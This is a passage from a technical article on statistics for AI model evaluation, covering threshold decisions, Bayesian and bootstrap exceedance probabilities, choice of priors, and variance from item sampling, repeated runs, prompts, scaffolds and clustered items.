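| PPO-7M | 94.1% | 0.2415 | 100 | Continue |
| PPO-10M | 95.7% | 0.5729 | 100 | Continue |
| SAC-1M | 88.0% | 0.0016 | 30 | Reject |
| SAC-2M | 99.0% | 0.9645 | 74 | Approve |

The rule rejected nine of the 12 controllers, all within 32 landings, and approved one. Simply comparing the observed rate with 95% would also have approved PPO-10M, whose q was only 0.57, and rejected PPO-7M, which still had about a one-in-four chance of meeting the requirement. Training reward was also a poor guide, since some high-reward landings were unsafe.

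The formula gives the reported values of q, 0.5729 for 96 safe landings out of 100 and 0.9645 for 99. But SAC-2M could not have been approved at landing 74 under the stated rule, so either that number or the description of the rule must be wrong. A controller with no failures is approved at landing 58, and one with a single failure at landing 92. A controller with two failures cannot be approved within 100 landings.

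Jiang and Yang leave the rule's behavior over repeated use to future work, but it can be calculated from the same two routes to approval. A controller just under the 95% requirement has a 5.1% chance of landing safely 58 times in a row, and a further 2.7% chance of failing once in the first 58 landings and then landing safely through the 92nd, so the rule would approve it about 8% of the time. The rule would approve a controller that lands safely 98% of the time in about half of cases, and one that does so 99% of the time in about 79% of cases.

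If the flat prior correctly describes the controllers that come up for testing, a bar of 0.95 for q guarantees that at least 95% of the approved ones meet the requirement, even though the tester checks after every landing. It does not limit the chance of a false approval to 5% for every controller.

### Repeated runs and graded answers

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from one right-or-wrong answer per question to several answers per question and more than two grades. Each question has its own posterior. For graded answers, this is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generalizes the beta distribution to more than two categories, such as correct, partly correct and refused. The evaluator assigns each category a weight, and exact formulas give the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the model's weighted score over the whole question set. With many questions,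 the posterior for this score is close to a normal curve, so the evaluator can use (μ − t)/σ to calculate the probability that the score exceeds a threshold t.

The weights can affect the conclusion. In the paper's tests on mathematics problems, the same model led under every selected marking scheme, but its margin varied. Some mid-ranked models changed places when the scheme penalised confident wrong answers.

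Hariri and colleagues mainly use the method to rank models. They tested it on two simulated models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 runs per question, the method's confidence in its ranking was about 87%, and it ranked the two models correctly 83.7% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence took about 199 runs. After 80 runs of 20 real models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, there were only 11 distinct ranks, because models that couldn't be separated at the 95% level shared a rank.

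With a flat prior on every question, the method ranks models exactly as their plain averages do, because it shifts every model's estimate by the same rule. But the shift can move an estimate across a threshold. If a model gets s right answers in N runs on a question, its estimated accuracy there is (s + 1)/(N + 2), which is closer to 50% than the observed rate. Averaging over questions doesn't remove this shift. A model that is right 85% of the time over eight runs per question gets an overall estimate of 78%, which is below an 80% threshold. With one run per question the estimate is 62%, and with 80 runs it is 84.1%.

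Independent flat priors on each question's accuracy do not produce a flat prior on the average. With 100 questions, they imply, before any data, an average accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of only 2.9 points. An analyst who wants to be neutral about overall accuracy has to put the flat prior on overall accuracy itself, or use a model that links the questions, as hierarchical models for clustered items do.

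Repeated runs also make it possible to apply a threshold to each question. Kher and colleagues calculate an exceedance probability for every prompt and combine them into a distribution for the number of prompts above the threshold. They compared two models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts. Repeated runs showed that the first model wins more than 75% of the time on 23 prompts and the second does so on about 20 others. In a single run, the first model won on 41 prompts, so the two looked interchangeable because these differences nearly cancelled out in the average.

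### How much the prior matters

Critics object that two analysts with the same score can report different probabilities. Bowyer and colleagues reply that their flat priors are broad enough for the benchmark results to determine the error bars. They think informative priors are hard to justify because the true background information is usually unavailable or unreliable.

A flat prior isn't neutral about an 80% threshold, because it gives true accuracy only a 20% chance of being above 80% before the test begins. The *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(½, ½), is another common default and puts more weight near 0% and 100%. The table compares these defaults with two informative priors, each equivalent to 20 imaginary items. The sceptic's prior, Beta(14, 6), has a mean of 70%, and the optimist's, Beta(18, 2), has a mean of 90%.

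| Prior | Chance above 80% before the test | After 17/20 | After 85/100 | After 850/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.88 | >0.9999 |
| Jeffreys | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | >0.9999 |
| Sceptical | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.77 | >0.9999 |
| Optimistic | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | >0.9999 |

With only 20 items, the objection is serious. The sceptic thinks the model is probably below the threshold, the optimist is 91% sure it is above, and both have calculated correctly. The optimist started at 92%, so someone who reads only the final figure learns mostly what the optimist already believed. Even the two defaults differ by seven percentage points.

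On 1,000 items, the four priors give nearly the same probability, because a prior worth 20 items has little influence on a test 50 times as large. A score of 850 is also far above the threshold, but the probabilities are still close after a score of 820. The sceptic's prior then gives 0.93, the flat prior 0.94 and the optimist's 0.96.

More data can't correct a prior that excludes the truth. The developer with 900 models at exactly 80% and 100 at exactly 90% might pick one at random and see it score 850 out of 1,000. If the developer is right about the mix, the probability that this model is above 80% is only about 0.2%, because a model at 80% is much more likely to score 850 than one at 90%. If some of the models are really at 85%, the calculation is badly wrong, and adding items won't fix it. A smooth prior that covers every accuracy avoids this problem.

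Past results can provide a stronger prior, since a new model often resembles its predecessor. Hariri and colleagues tested this with eight simulated models, each slightly altered to imitate an update. They used between one and 16 runs of the old version as prior data for the new one. Up to four old runs per question improved the ranking when there were few new runs. With eight or 16, the early benefit became a disadvantage as new runs accumulated, because the old results outweighed the new. They did not find a general rule for how much weight to give an old model. This matters even more for a safety threshold, because a developer who uses a predecessor's results is assuming part of what the test is meant to measure.

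### Reporting a range of probabilities

An analyst who can't defend a single prior can use several. *Imprecise probability* replaces the prior with a whole set of plausible ones, updates each of them with the data, and reports the lowest and highest answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, build such a method, HIP-LLM. They illustrate the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten and priors Beta(a, b), where a and b can each be anything from 1 to 3. The posterior mean then runs from 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which doesn't match its own formula.)

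The same set of priors gives these ranges for the probability that a model is above 80%:

| Score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 17/20 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 85/100 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 850/1,000 | >0.9999 | >0.9999 |

The range shows readers how much the prior matters, and it fits the earlier decision rule. If a bad deployment loses four times what a good one gains, the bar for deploying is 0.80. That bar lies inside the range for 85 out of 100, so reasonable people could disagree about whether to deploy, and the obvious next step is to run more items. After 850 out of 1,000, the choice of prior no longer affects the decision.

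HIP-LLM itself is more elaborate. It groups tasks into domains such as coding and reasoning, uses results in one part of a domain to inform estimates for the others, and weights each part by how often users need it. An assessor can state a vague prior belief, for example that reliability is between 80% and 90%, and give it the weight of 30 to 100 earlier observations. The output includes a range for the probability that the next several tasks will all succeed. With a single flat prior, even a model that scored 85 out of 100 has only about a 20% chance of getting the next ten items all right.

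Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a known overall success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 answers and the correct task weights, HIP-LLM's 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%, compared with 54.9% to 60.6% for separate flat priors. Allowing for many priors therefore reduced precision only slightly at that sample size. Their results for ten times as much data are harder to use, because in two of the three settings the reported range of medians lies entirely outside the 90% interval that should contain it.

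Someone still has to choose the set of priors. If a and b can run from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 3, the range of probabilities for 17 correct out of 20 widens from 0.31–0.70 to 0.003–0.88. A narrow set can make a small test look more decisive than it is, but if the set is wide enough, readers can learn almost nothing from the result.

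## Third view: resample the observed results

The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed results to estimate how a statistic would vary if someone collected the data again. It doesn't require the analyst to choose a prior or know a formula for how a score varies. Efron (1979) introduced it as a general method in *Bootstrap Methods*.

The main advantage of resampling is that one procedure works for almost any metric. The binomial distribution describes a count of right answers, but many evaluations report something else, such as an F-score, a weighted average, the word overlap between a model's summary and a human's, or grades from another model. Each of these would need its own formula, and some have no convenient one. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes evaluation software that can compute a bootstrap interval for each of them. Efron's examples include the median, for which an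 older method, the jackknife, gives wrong error estimates even on large samples.

The bootstrap can also account for structure in the data. If several questions concern the same passage, the analyst can resample whole passages rather than individual questions. If two models answered the same questions, the analyst can draw the same questions for both, so that an unusually hard draw lowers both scores.

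### The algorithm

1. Put the n item results in a pool. For a score of 17 out of 20, the pool holds 17 right answers and 3 wrong ones.
2. Draw a result at random, record it and put it back, until there are n recorded results. This new set is a *resample*. Some of the original results appear in it several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the metric on the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically between 1,000 and 10,000.
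5. Summarise the values. Their standard deviation estimates the standard error, the middle 95% of them form the *percentile interval*, and the share of them above t is the figure that bears on a threshold.

Putting each result back is essential. Otherwise every resample would contain the same n results and have the same score.

Suppose a model has to flag urgent messages among 100 from patients. It flags 48, of which 40 are urgent, and it misses 6 other urgent ones. The F1 score combines the share of flagged messages that are urgent with the share of urgent messages that the model flags:

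F1 = 2 × 40/(2 × 40 + 8 + 6) ≈ 0.85

Both the numerator and the denominator of F1 change from sample to sample, so no binomial formula applies. The bootstrap draws 100 messages with replacement, recounts the hits, false alarms and misses, and recalculates F1. About 88% of resamples have an F1 above 0.80.

El Jurdi and Colliot (2022), in *How Precise Are Performance Estimates for Typical Medical Image Segmentation Tasks?*, compared the bootstrap with the usual formula on another metric. Their model outlined the hippocampus in 110 brain scans, and they scored each scan from 0 to 100 by how well the outline overlapped with the reference. The average score was 80.7. With 15,000 resamples, the bootstrap gave a standard error of 1.02 points and a 95% interval 3.99 points wide. The formula gave the same standard error and an interval 4.02 points wide. The two methods gave nearly the same results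 even though the scores were somewhat skewed.

### Right-or-wrong items need no simulation

When items are simply right or wrong, the answer is available without a computer drawing anything. Each draw is right with probability k/n, whatever the earlier draws were, and there are n draws. The number of right answers in a resample, X*, is therefore exactly binomial:

P(X* = j) = C(n, j) × (k/n)ʲ × (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ʲ

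Efron uses this as the simplest example of the method. The resampled accuracy X*/n has a mean of p̂ = k/n, the observed accuracy, and a standard deviation of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). The usual error bars are based on this same standard error, so the bootstrap adds only the binomial's exact shape here.

Simulation adds noise. With 1,000 resamples, a share near 0.65 has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so two analysts with the same 20 answers might report 0.63 and 0.67. More resamples reduce this noise but not the uncertainty from having only 20 items. Mitra lists the Wilson interval as the closed-form method for plain accuracy, and warns that percentile intervals can be biased when samples are small or metrics are skewed.

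### Resamples that land on the threshold

For 17 out of 20 and a threshold of 80%, a resample is above the threshold if it has at least 17 right answers. Adding the probabilities of 17, 18, 19 and 20 gives

0.243 + 0.229 + 0.137 + 0.039 ≈ 0.65

Another 18% of resamples have exactly 16 right answers, or 80%. Counting those as well raises the share from about 0.65 to 0.83. In code, this only changes `>` to `>=`, but it affects the result enough that a report has to state which one it uses.

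The gap is large because a 20-item test has few possible scores. The share of resamples above the threshold is 0.65 for every threshold from 80% to just under 85%, since no resample can score between those two values. With 100 items, only 4% of resamples score exactly 80%, and with 1,000 items almost none do.

A natural compromise is to count each tie as half, which gives 0.74 for the 20-item score. Readers still need to know how ties were counted, because counting none of them gives 0.65, counting all of them gives 0.83, and both are arithmetically correct.

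### Why the share is not a posterior probability

The bootstrap share is a pass probability, calculated as if the model's true accuracy were equal to its observed accuracy. The 0.83, for example, is the figure in the first table of pass probabilities for a model at 85% on 20 items. The 0.65 is therefore not the probability that the model's true accuracy is above 80%. That would be a posterior probability, which treats the score as fixed and the accuracy as uncertain.

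As Efron explains, the bootstrap gives the desired distribution if the population looks exactly like the sample. Here that means a population in which the model gets exactly 17 of every 20 items right, but many other populations could have produced the same score.

Turning the calculation around would be harmless if the spread of scores around true accuracy were symmetrical and the same at every accuracy. A score at least five points too low would then be as likely as one at least five points too high, and an analyst could center the same curve on either the true accuracy or the observed score. This condition nearly holds in the middle of the scale on long tests, but it fails on a 20-item test because the distribution of scores is skewed and its width depends on true accuracy.

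For 17 correct answers out of 20, the 95% bootstrap percentile interval runs from 70% to 100%, while the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 62% to 97%. Both ends of the bootstrap interval are too high, so it makes the model look more accurate than the evidence supports.

### The Bayesian bootstrap

In 1981 Rubin proposed the *Bayesian bootstrap*, a version that does give a posterior distribution. It keeps all n results and gives them random weights that add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1, which makes every possible set of weights equally likely. The analyst calculates the weighted accuracy, draws new weights, and repeats.

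Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, explain the difference between the two methods in terms of missing data. We would know a model's true accuracy if we could see its answers to every item in the population, so a Bayesian imagines the missing answers. For a score of 17 out of 20, the observed results can be represented by an urn with 17 white balls for right answers and 3 black balls for wrong ones. The Bayesian bootstrap repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with a new ball of the same colour. The share of white balls eventually settles at some value, which is one draw of θ. Starting again from the original 20 balls gives another draw. Efron's bootstrap draws 20 balls from the original urn, returning each one without adding any, so it produces possible scores on a 20-item test rather than possible values of true accuracy.

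For right-or-wrong items, the total weight on the right answers follows Beta(k, n − k), so this method needs no simulation either. The accuracy can take any value between 0 and 1, so ties are not a problem. *Bayesian Bootstrap Inference for the ROC Surface*, a 2018 paper on diagnostic tests, describes the same contrast between smooth weights and the ordinary bootstrap's weights, which change in steps of 1/n. The table compares the methods for a threshold of 80%.

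| Score | Bootstrap, above 80% | Bootstrap, at or above 80% | Bootstrap, ties as half | Bayesian bootstrap | Exceedance probability, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17/20 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 85/100 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 850/1,000 | >0.9999 | >0.9999 | >0.9999 | >0.9999 | >0.9999 |

The ordinary bootstrap comes close to the Bayesian one even on 20 items if ties count as half. Hjort (1991), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, gives the general reason, which is that the two distributions have the same mean and their variances differ only by a factor of n/(n + 1). The Bayesian version is about twice as skewed, but skew matters little once n is large. Hjort concludes that reading a bootstrap histogram as a posterior is "formally incorrect" but not far wrong, and proves that this reading agrees on large samples with four other approaches,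 including an exact Bayesian analysis.

The agreement is with the posterior Beta(k, n − k), which comes from the prior Beta(0, 0). This improper prior has density proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so it is concentrated near 0% and 100%, as if the model probably got everything right or everything wrong. The flat prior adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which lowers the probability for 17 out of 20 from 0.76 to 0.63. The 0.65 in the first column is close to the flat prior's 0.63 only by coincidence, because of where the ties fall.

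An analyst who reads the share as a probability has therefore used a prior without choosing it. Rubin saw this as a limitation of both methods. He wrote that they rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions" and advised against using either without considering whether those assumptions are reasonable.

### Perfect scores and zero scores

If a model gets all 20 items right, there are no wrong answers to draw, so every resample scores 20 out of 20. The share of resamples above 80% is therefore exactly 1, and so is the share above 99%. With a flat prior, the exceedance probability is 0.991 for the 80% threshold but only 0.19 for the 99% threshold. If a model gets every item wrong, the bootstrap share is 0.

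Even with only three answers, all of them right, the share of resamples above the threshold is 1, although a model with a true accuracy of 80% gets three out of three about half the time. Taking more resamples doesn't help, and neither does the Bayesian bootstrap, since all of its weight also falls on right answers. *Generalized Bayesian Ensemble Survival Tree (GBEST) model* (2025), a paper on predicting survival times, explains that this happens because both methods give zero probability to any value missing from the sample.

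Hjort's remedy is to mix a prior guess into the pool. Suppose the analyst adds two imaginary answers, one right and one wrong, to the 20 right ones and draws resamples of 22. About 99.7% of these score above 80%, close to the flat prior's 99.1%. The result is no longer automatically 1, but the analyst must again choose a prior.

### Resampling to a different test size

A tester who wants to know how the score would behave on a longer or shorter test can draw m results instead of n. With replacement, the number of right answers follows Binomial(m, k/n), so the share of resamples that reach the threshold is again the pass probability for a model whose true accuracy is k/n. After 17 right answers out of 20, the share of resamples at or above 80% rises from 0.83 with 20 draws to 0.93 with 100 and more than 0.999 with 1,000.

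The model has answered only 20 questions, and resampling those answers adds no evidence that its accuracy is 85%. The beta-binomial prediction accounts for the uncertainty in that figure. The bootstrap version is still useful for planning, as long as the tester presents 85% as an assumption.

Drawing without replacement causes the opposite confusion. Each draw is then a subset of the original results, and the standard deviation of the subset scores is

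√(p̂(1 − p̂)/m) × √((n − m)/(n − 1))

The second factor shrinks to zero as m approaches n, because large subsets consist of nearly the same items. For example, if a model answers 85 of 100 items correctly, every subset of 95 items contains at least 80 correct answers and so scores at least 84%. All such subsets are therefore above a threshold of 80%, yet the p-value for the full test is 0.13.

#### Subsets of 110 scans

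El Jurdi and Colliot's results show this. For each of several subset sizes, they drew 100 random subsets from their 110 scans and calculated the average overlap score in each subset. The table compares the spread of those averages with two calculations from the full set's standard deviation of 10.75 points.

| Scans in each subset | Observed spread of averages | Expected without replacement | Standard error on a new test of that size |
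|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| 20 | 2.16 | 2.18 | 2.40 |
| 30 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 1.96 |
| 50 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 1.08 |
| 110 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.02 |

The observed spread follows the formula for drawing without replacement almost exactly. At 100 scans it is about a third of a point, but the real standard error is more than three times as large, and at 110 scans the standard error is still about a point. Someone who plotted only the observed spread might therefore think the average is more precise than it is. El Jurdi and Colliot avoid this error because they calculate a standard error for every subset and base their conclusions on that.

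Their small subsets also show a weakness of the bootstrap. On 10 scans, the bootstrap standard error averaged 2.59 points, about a quarter below the 3.40 that the full set implies. A few scans had much lower scores than the rest, and when a subset misses them, the bootstrap can't account for them because it resamples only the scans in the subset.

#### The 250-item recommendation

In *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) tested how many questions an evaluation needs. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions in each of seven languages. They measured the accuracy of a Llama 3.1 model on random samples of 10 to 500 questions, in steps of 10, and calculated the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/s), where p is the accuracy and s is the number of questions. Accuracy began to stabilise between 250 and 500 questions, and they concluded that 250 or more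 are enough for reliable results. They describe their main results as statistically significant because those experiments used 500 questions per language.

The standard-error formula is correct, but the error doesn't level off at 250 questions. For a model with 50% accuracy, the standard error is 15.8 points on 10 questions, 3.2 on 250 and 2.2 on 500. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, its curve looks steep on the left and flat on the right whatever range is plotted. If the samples had run from 100 to 5,000 questions, the curve would have seemed to settle at around 2,500.

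The steadier accuracy line is also weak evidence. How weak depends on how Hengle and colleagues drew the questions, which they don't specify. If they drew without replacement from all 1,000, two samples of 500 would share 250 questions on average, and the spread between samples would be about 30% smaller than the standard error. If they drew the same way from a fixed set of 500, the last sample would be the whole set, so the line would have to settle. Drawing with replacement would keep the spread from vanishing, but the samples would still come from one benchmark.

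Whether 250 questions are enough depends on the claim. At 50% accuracy, 250 questions give a 95% interval of about six points either way, which is plenty to show that a model at 70% is above a 50% threshold. Showing the same for a model at 55% needs about 615 questions for 80% power, using the sample-size formula from the exact-test section. Significance also applies to a particular comparison, and no sample size guarantees it for a whole set of results.

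### How often a model ranks first

A ranking is also a threshold claim, since one model beats another when the difference between their scores is above zero. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with a billion parameters each on 11 tasks. One, TGTree, learned from text with added markers for grammatical structure. Another, Pause-2, learned from text with two dummy symbols after each word or word fragment, to give it a similar amount of extra computation. TGTree's average accuracy was 55.88%, almost equal to Pause-2's 55.80%.

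Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 resamples and counted how often each model had the highest average:

| Model | First place, all 11 tasks | First place, without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| TGTree | 52.18% | 27.00% |
| Pause-2 | 42.27% | 67.30% |
| Pause-1 | 5.55% | 5.70% |

The shares are more informative than a ranked list, which would simply put TGTree first. They also show how much TGTree's position depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which it beat Pause-2 by 4.16 points. Pause-2 usually wins when that task is left out.

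This example resamples whole tasks, whereas the earlier ones resampled items. A resample might include BoolQ three times and leave out four other tasks, and about 35% of resamples don't include BoolQ. So the 52.18% measures how sensitive first place is to the choice of tasks, not the probability that TGTree is the better model on these 11.

The choice of what to resample matters even more for a threshold on average accuracy. Wang and colleagues resampled tasks and got a 95% interval of 48.4% to 63.1% for TGTree's average. They also resampled the questions within each task, and combining the per-task intervals gives a range of about 55.0% to 56.8% for the average over the same 11 tasks. If the threshold were 54%, TGTree's average would exceed it in nearly every resample of questions but in only about two-thirds of the resamples of tasks.

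## Which questions and which outputs the probability covers

Exact tests and Bayesian posteriors also involve the choice of whether to resample tasks or questions, though their formulas don't show it. Before calculating any probability, the analyst has to decide whether repeating the evaluation would change the questions, the model's answers to them, or both.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

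NIST's *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy* differ in which questions they cover. Let x be the chance that a model answers a particular item correctly on a fresh run. Benchmark accuracy is the average of x over the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is the average of x over the whole population of items. If a model gets 85 of 100 items right, 85% is the natural estimate of both. Random variation in the model's answers can make this estimate differ from either accuracy. For generalized accuracy there is a second source of error, because the test items may happen to be easier or harder than the population as a whole. The same data therefore give a narrower interval for benchmark accuracy.

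That interval supports a narrower claim. Wang thinks a fixed set of questions is enough when those questions are themselves the goal, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. Few safety thresholds are like that. A developer who tests whether a model can help with virology has little interest in the particular questions on the test.

### Differences between items and randomness within them

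Suppose the model answers each item K times, and the item's score is the share of right answers. The score of one item then varies with variance x(1 − x)/K. Miller splits the variance of the overall average into a part due to the choice of items and a part due to the randomness of the answers:

Variance for generalized accuracy = [Var(x) + E(x(1 − x))/K]/n

Var(x) measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model, and E(x(1 − x)) is the average randomness within an item. If the items are fixed, differences between them can't move the score, so only the second part remains:

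Variance for benchmark accuracy = E(x(1 − x))/(nK)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. With one answer per item, the two parts of the first formula add up to θ(1 − θ), because Var(x) is E(x²) − θ² and E(x(1 − x)) is θ − E(x²). This is the binomial variance, so the binomial methods need no information about difficulty in this case. The exceedance probability of 0.88 for 85 out of 100 therefore refers to generalized accuracy.

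The table compares three imaginary tests on which the model's true accuracy is 85%. The figures are standard errors in percentage points.

| Chance of a right answer | Generalized, 100 items × 1 answer | Generalized, 100 × 10 | Generalized, 1,000 × 1 | Benchmark, 100 × 1 | Benchmark, 100 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on every item | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 100% on 70% of items, 50% on the rest | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
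| 100% on 85% of items, 0% on the rest | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

If the model has the same chance of passing each item, ten answers to each of 100 items give as much information as single answers to 1,000 items. If it always passes some items and always fails the others, only new items add information about generalized accuracy. On the mixed test, a score of 85% from ten answers per item is 5.8 standard errors above the 80% threshold for benchmark accuracy, but only 2.0 for generalized accuracy. Under the normal approximation with a flat prior, the probability of exceeding the threshold is over 0.9999 for benchmark accuracy and about 0.98 for generalized accuracy.

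Miller considers the case where the probability x of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Var(x) is then 1/12, and the average variance from sampling answers to the same item is 1/6. Compared with one answer per item, two answers cut the variance of the mean score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Repeats may help much less than that in practice. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for generalized accuracy by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes their word choices less random.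 Repeats would probably help more at a higher temperature.

In the same data, five answers to each of 99 problems make 495 results. Pooling all 495 in one binomial formula gave an interval that was about half as wide as it should have been for accuracy on new problems, and about twice as wide for accuracy on the fixed 99.

Repeats can still be worth paying for when items are expensive. If a new item costs c₁ and another answer costs c₂, the most precise use of a fixed budget is to collect

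K = √[E(x(1 − x)) × c₁/(Var(x) × c₂)]

answers per item. With the median values from the programming problems, that is about five answers when an item costs 100 times as much as an answer. An evaluator also needs at least two runs to find out which row of the table a test resembles, since a single run can't separate the two parts of the variance.

Wang finds that averaging over repeats usually helps a lot, but mostly studies differences between two models' scores on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It doesn't cancel when a single model's score is compared with a threshold.

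### When nothing is left to vary

If a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 17 of a benchmark's 20 questions right, its accuracy on that benchmark is exactly 85%, and the probability that this accuracy exceeds 80% is 1. If a report gives such a model a 0.63 probability of exceeding 80%, that probability must cover more than those 20 questions and the model's fixed answers to them. Usually it covers a population of similar questions. It could also cover outputs at a higher temperature or differently worded prompts, and each choice could give a different probability.

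Wang gives an example of the uncertainty that remains even when models answer without any randomness. Two such models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. The second is certainly better on those 100 questions, but each model's number of right answers would have a standard deviation of 5 across different sets of 100, so there is little reason to expect the second to score higher on another set.

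A sceptic can fairly call the wider population imaginary, because test writers rarely draw their questions at random from anything. Zhou and colleagues took the newest problems on a website, and they call their own population reading an idealisation. This doesn't justify using the narrower interval instead. The wider one estimates how far the score would have moved with another equally good set of questions, and a claim that fails even this test is unlikely to hold under less ideal conditions.

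Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it nearly deterministic, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so chances above one half become 1 and those below become 0. Var(x) triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can no longer reduce the variance. In another example, the chances are spread evenly from one third to 1, and temperature zero raises true accuracy from 67% to 75%. With a threshold of 70%, the model would pass at temperature zero but fall short at the setting people use.

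Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which the computing infrastructure alone shifted results by up to nine percentage points at that setting.

### Simple averages and mixed models

NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the agency's February 2026 study, shows what the choice of target does to real intervals. NIST tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and on two broader benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It compared a simple average, with the usual standard error, with two alternatives. One collects several answers per item and uses a separate formula for each kind of accuracy. The other is a *generalized linear mixed model*. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy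 but different intervals:

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, and the widest |
| Several answers per item, separate formulas | Valid and narrow | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not compared | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone who compared such a pair without specifying which accuracy they meant could therefore defend saying either that the models differed significantly or that they didn't.

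In its usual form, a mixed model describes the chance of a right answer through its log-odds:

log(x/(1 − x)) = the model's ability + the item's easiness

It treats each item's easiness as a random draw from a distribution, usually a normal curve, and estimates the curve's spread from the results. Generalized accuracy is the average of x over the whole curve, including items that nobody has written.

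The assumed curve also provides much of the extra precision. The mixed model assumes that difficulty follows a particular curve and that the items are independent, while a plain average requires no assumption about how difficulty varies. If a test contains a block of faulty questions that no model can answer, the curve is wrong and the narrow interval may be wrong too. NIST claims the gain in precision only for well-specified models, and adds that fitting one gives an evaluator some ways to check the assumptions.

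A fitted model also separates the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers to the same question, a distinction that average accuracy doesn't show. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One consists of questions about small tables of data, and the other of questions about whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent when repeating a table question than a logic question, but their results varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator who can collect only a fixed number of answers should therefore use more of them on new questions for the tables task, and can expect repeats to help more on the logic task.

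### Prompts and scaffolds

A fixed model has a fixed prompt and fixed settings, but readers often think a score describes the model in general. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies a mixed-effects model to 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks for AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its outputs into actions. The paper measures reliability as the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models, because some models do better with one scaffold and some with another. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the tests cover so few scaffolds.

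Threshold claims are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold than rankings are. A scaffold that adds five points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged but can raise a model's score above the threshold.

Prompt wording causes the same difficulty. If a claim covers many possible wordings, the variance for generalized accuracy needs an extra term, σ²/V, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's true accuracy across wordings and V is the number of wordings tested. Suppose σ is three points and the evaluator uses one wording. With 100 items and a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 4.7 points, compared with 3.6 without the extra term. With 10,000 items, it is still 3.0 points, compared with 0.4. In Messing's simulations, intervals that leave out such variation become less trustworthy as items are added.

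The size of σ depends heavily on the task. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small models with the instruction placed next to the input and away from it. Moving the instruction away lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points on two tests of labeling short texts. On two reasoning tests, it changed accuracy by at most about 6 points in either direction.

A claim about "the model" has to allow for this variation, but a claim about one product that will always use the tested prompt and scaffold does not.

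### Items that come in clusters

The formulas for generalized accuracy also assume that the items were sampled independently, which is false when they come in clusters. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, five on each of 20 passages, and gets all five right on 17 passages and all five wrong on the other three. Its score is 85 out of 100, but the evidence amounts to only 17 successes on 20 passages.

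The *clustered standard error* that Miller recommends takes this into account. With s for the score on an item and s̄ for the average score, it is

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ (sum of s − s̄ within the cluster)²]

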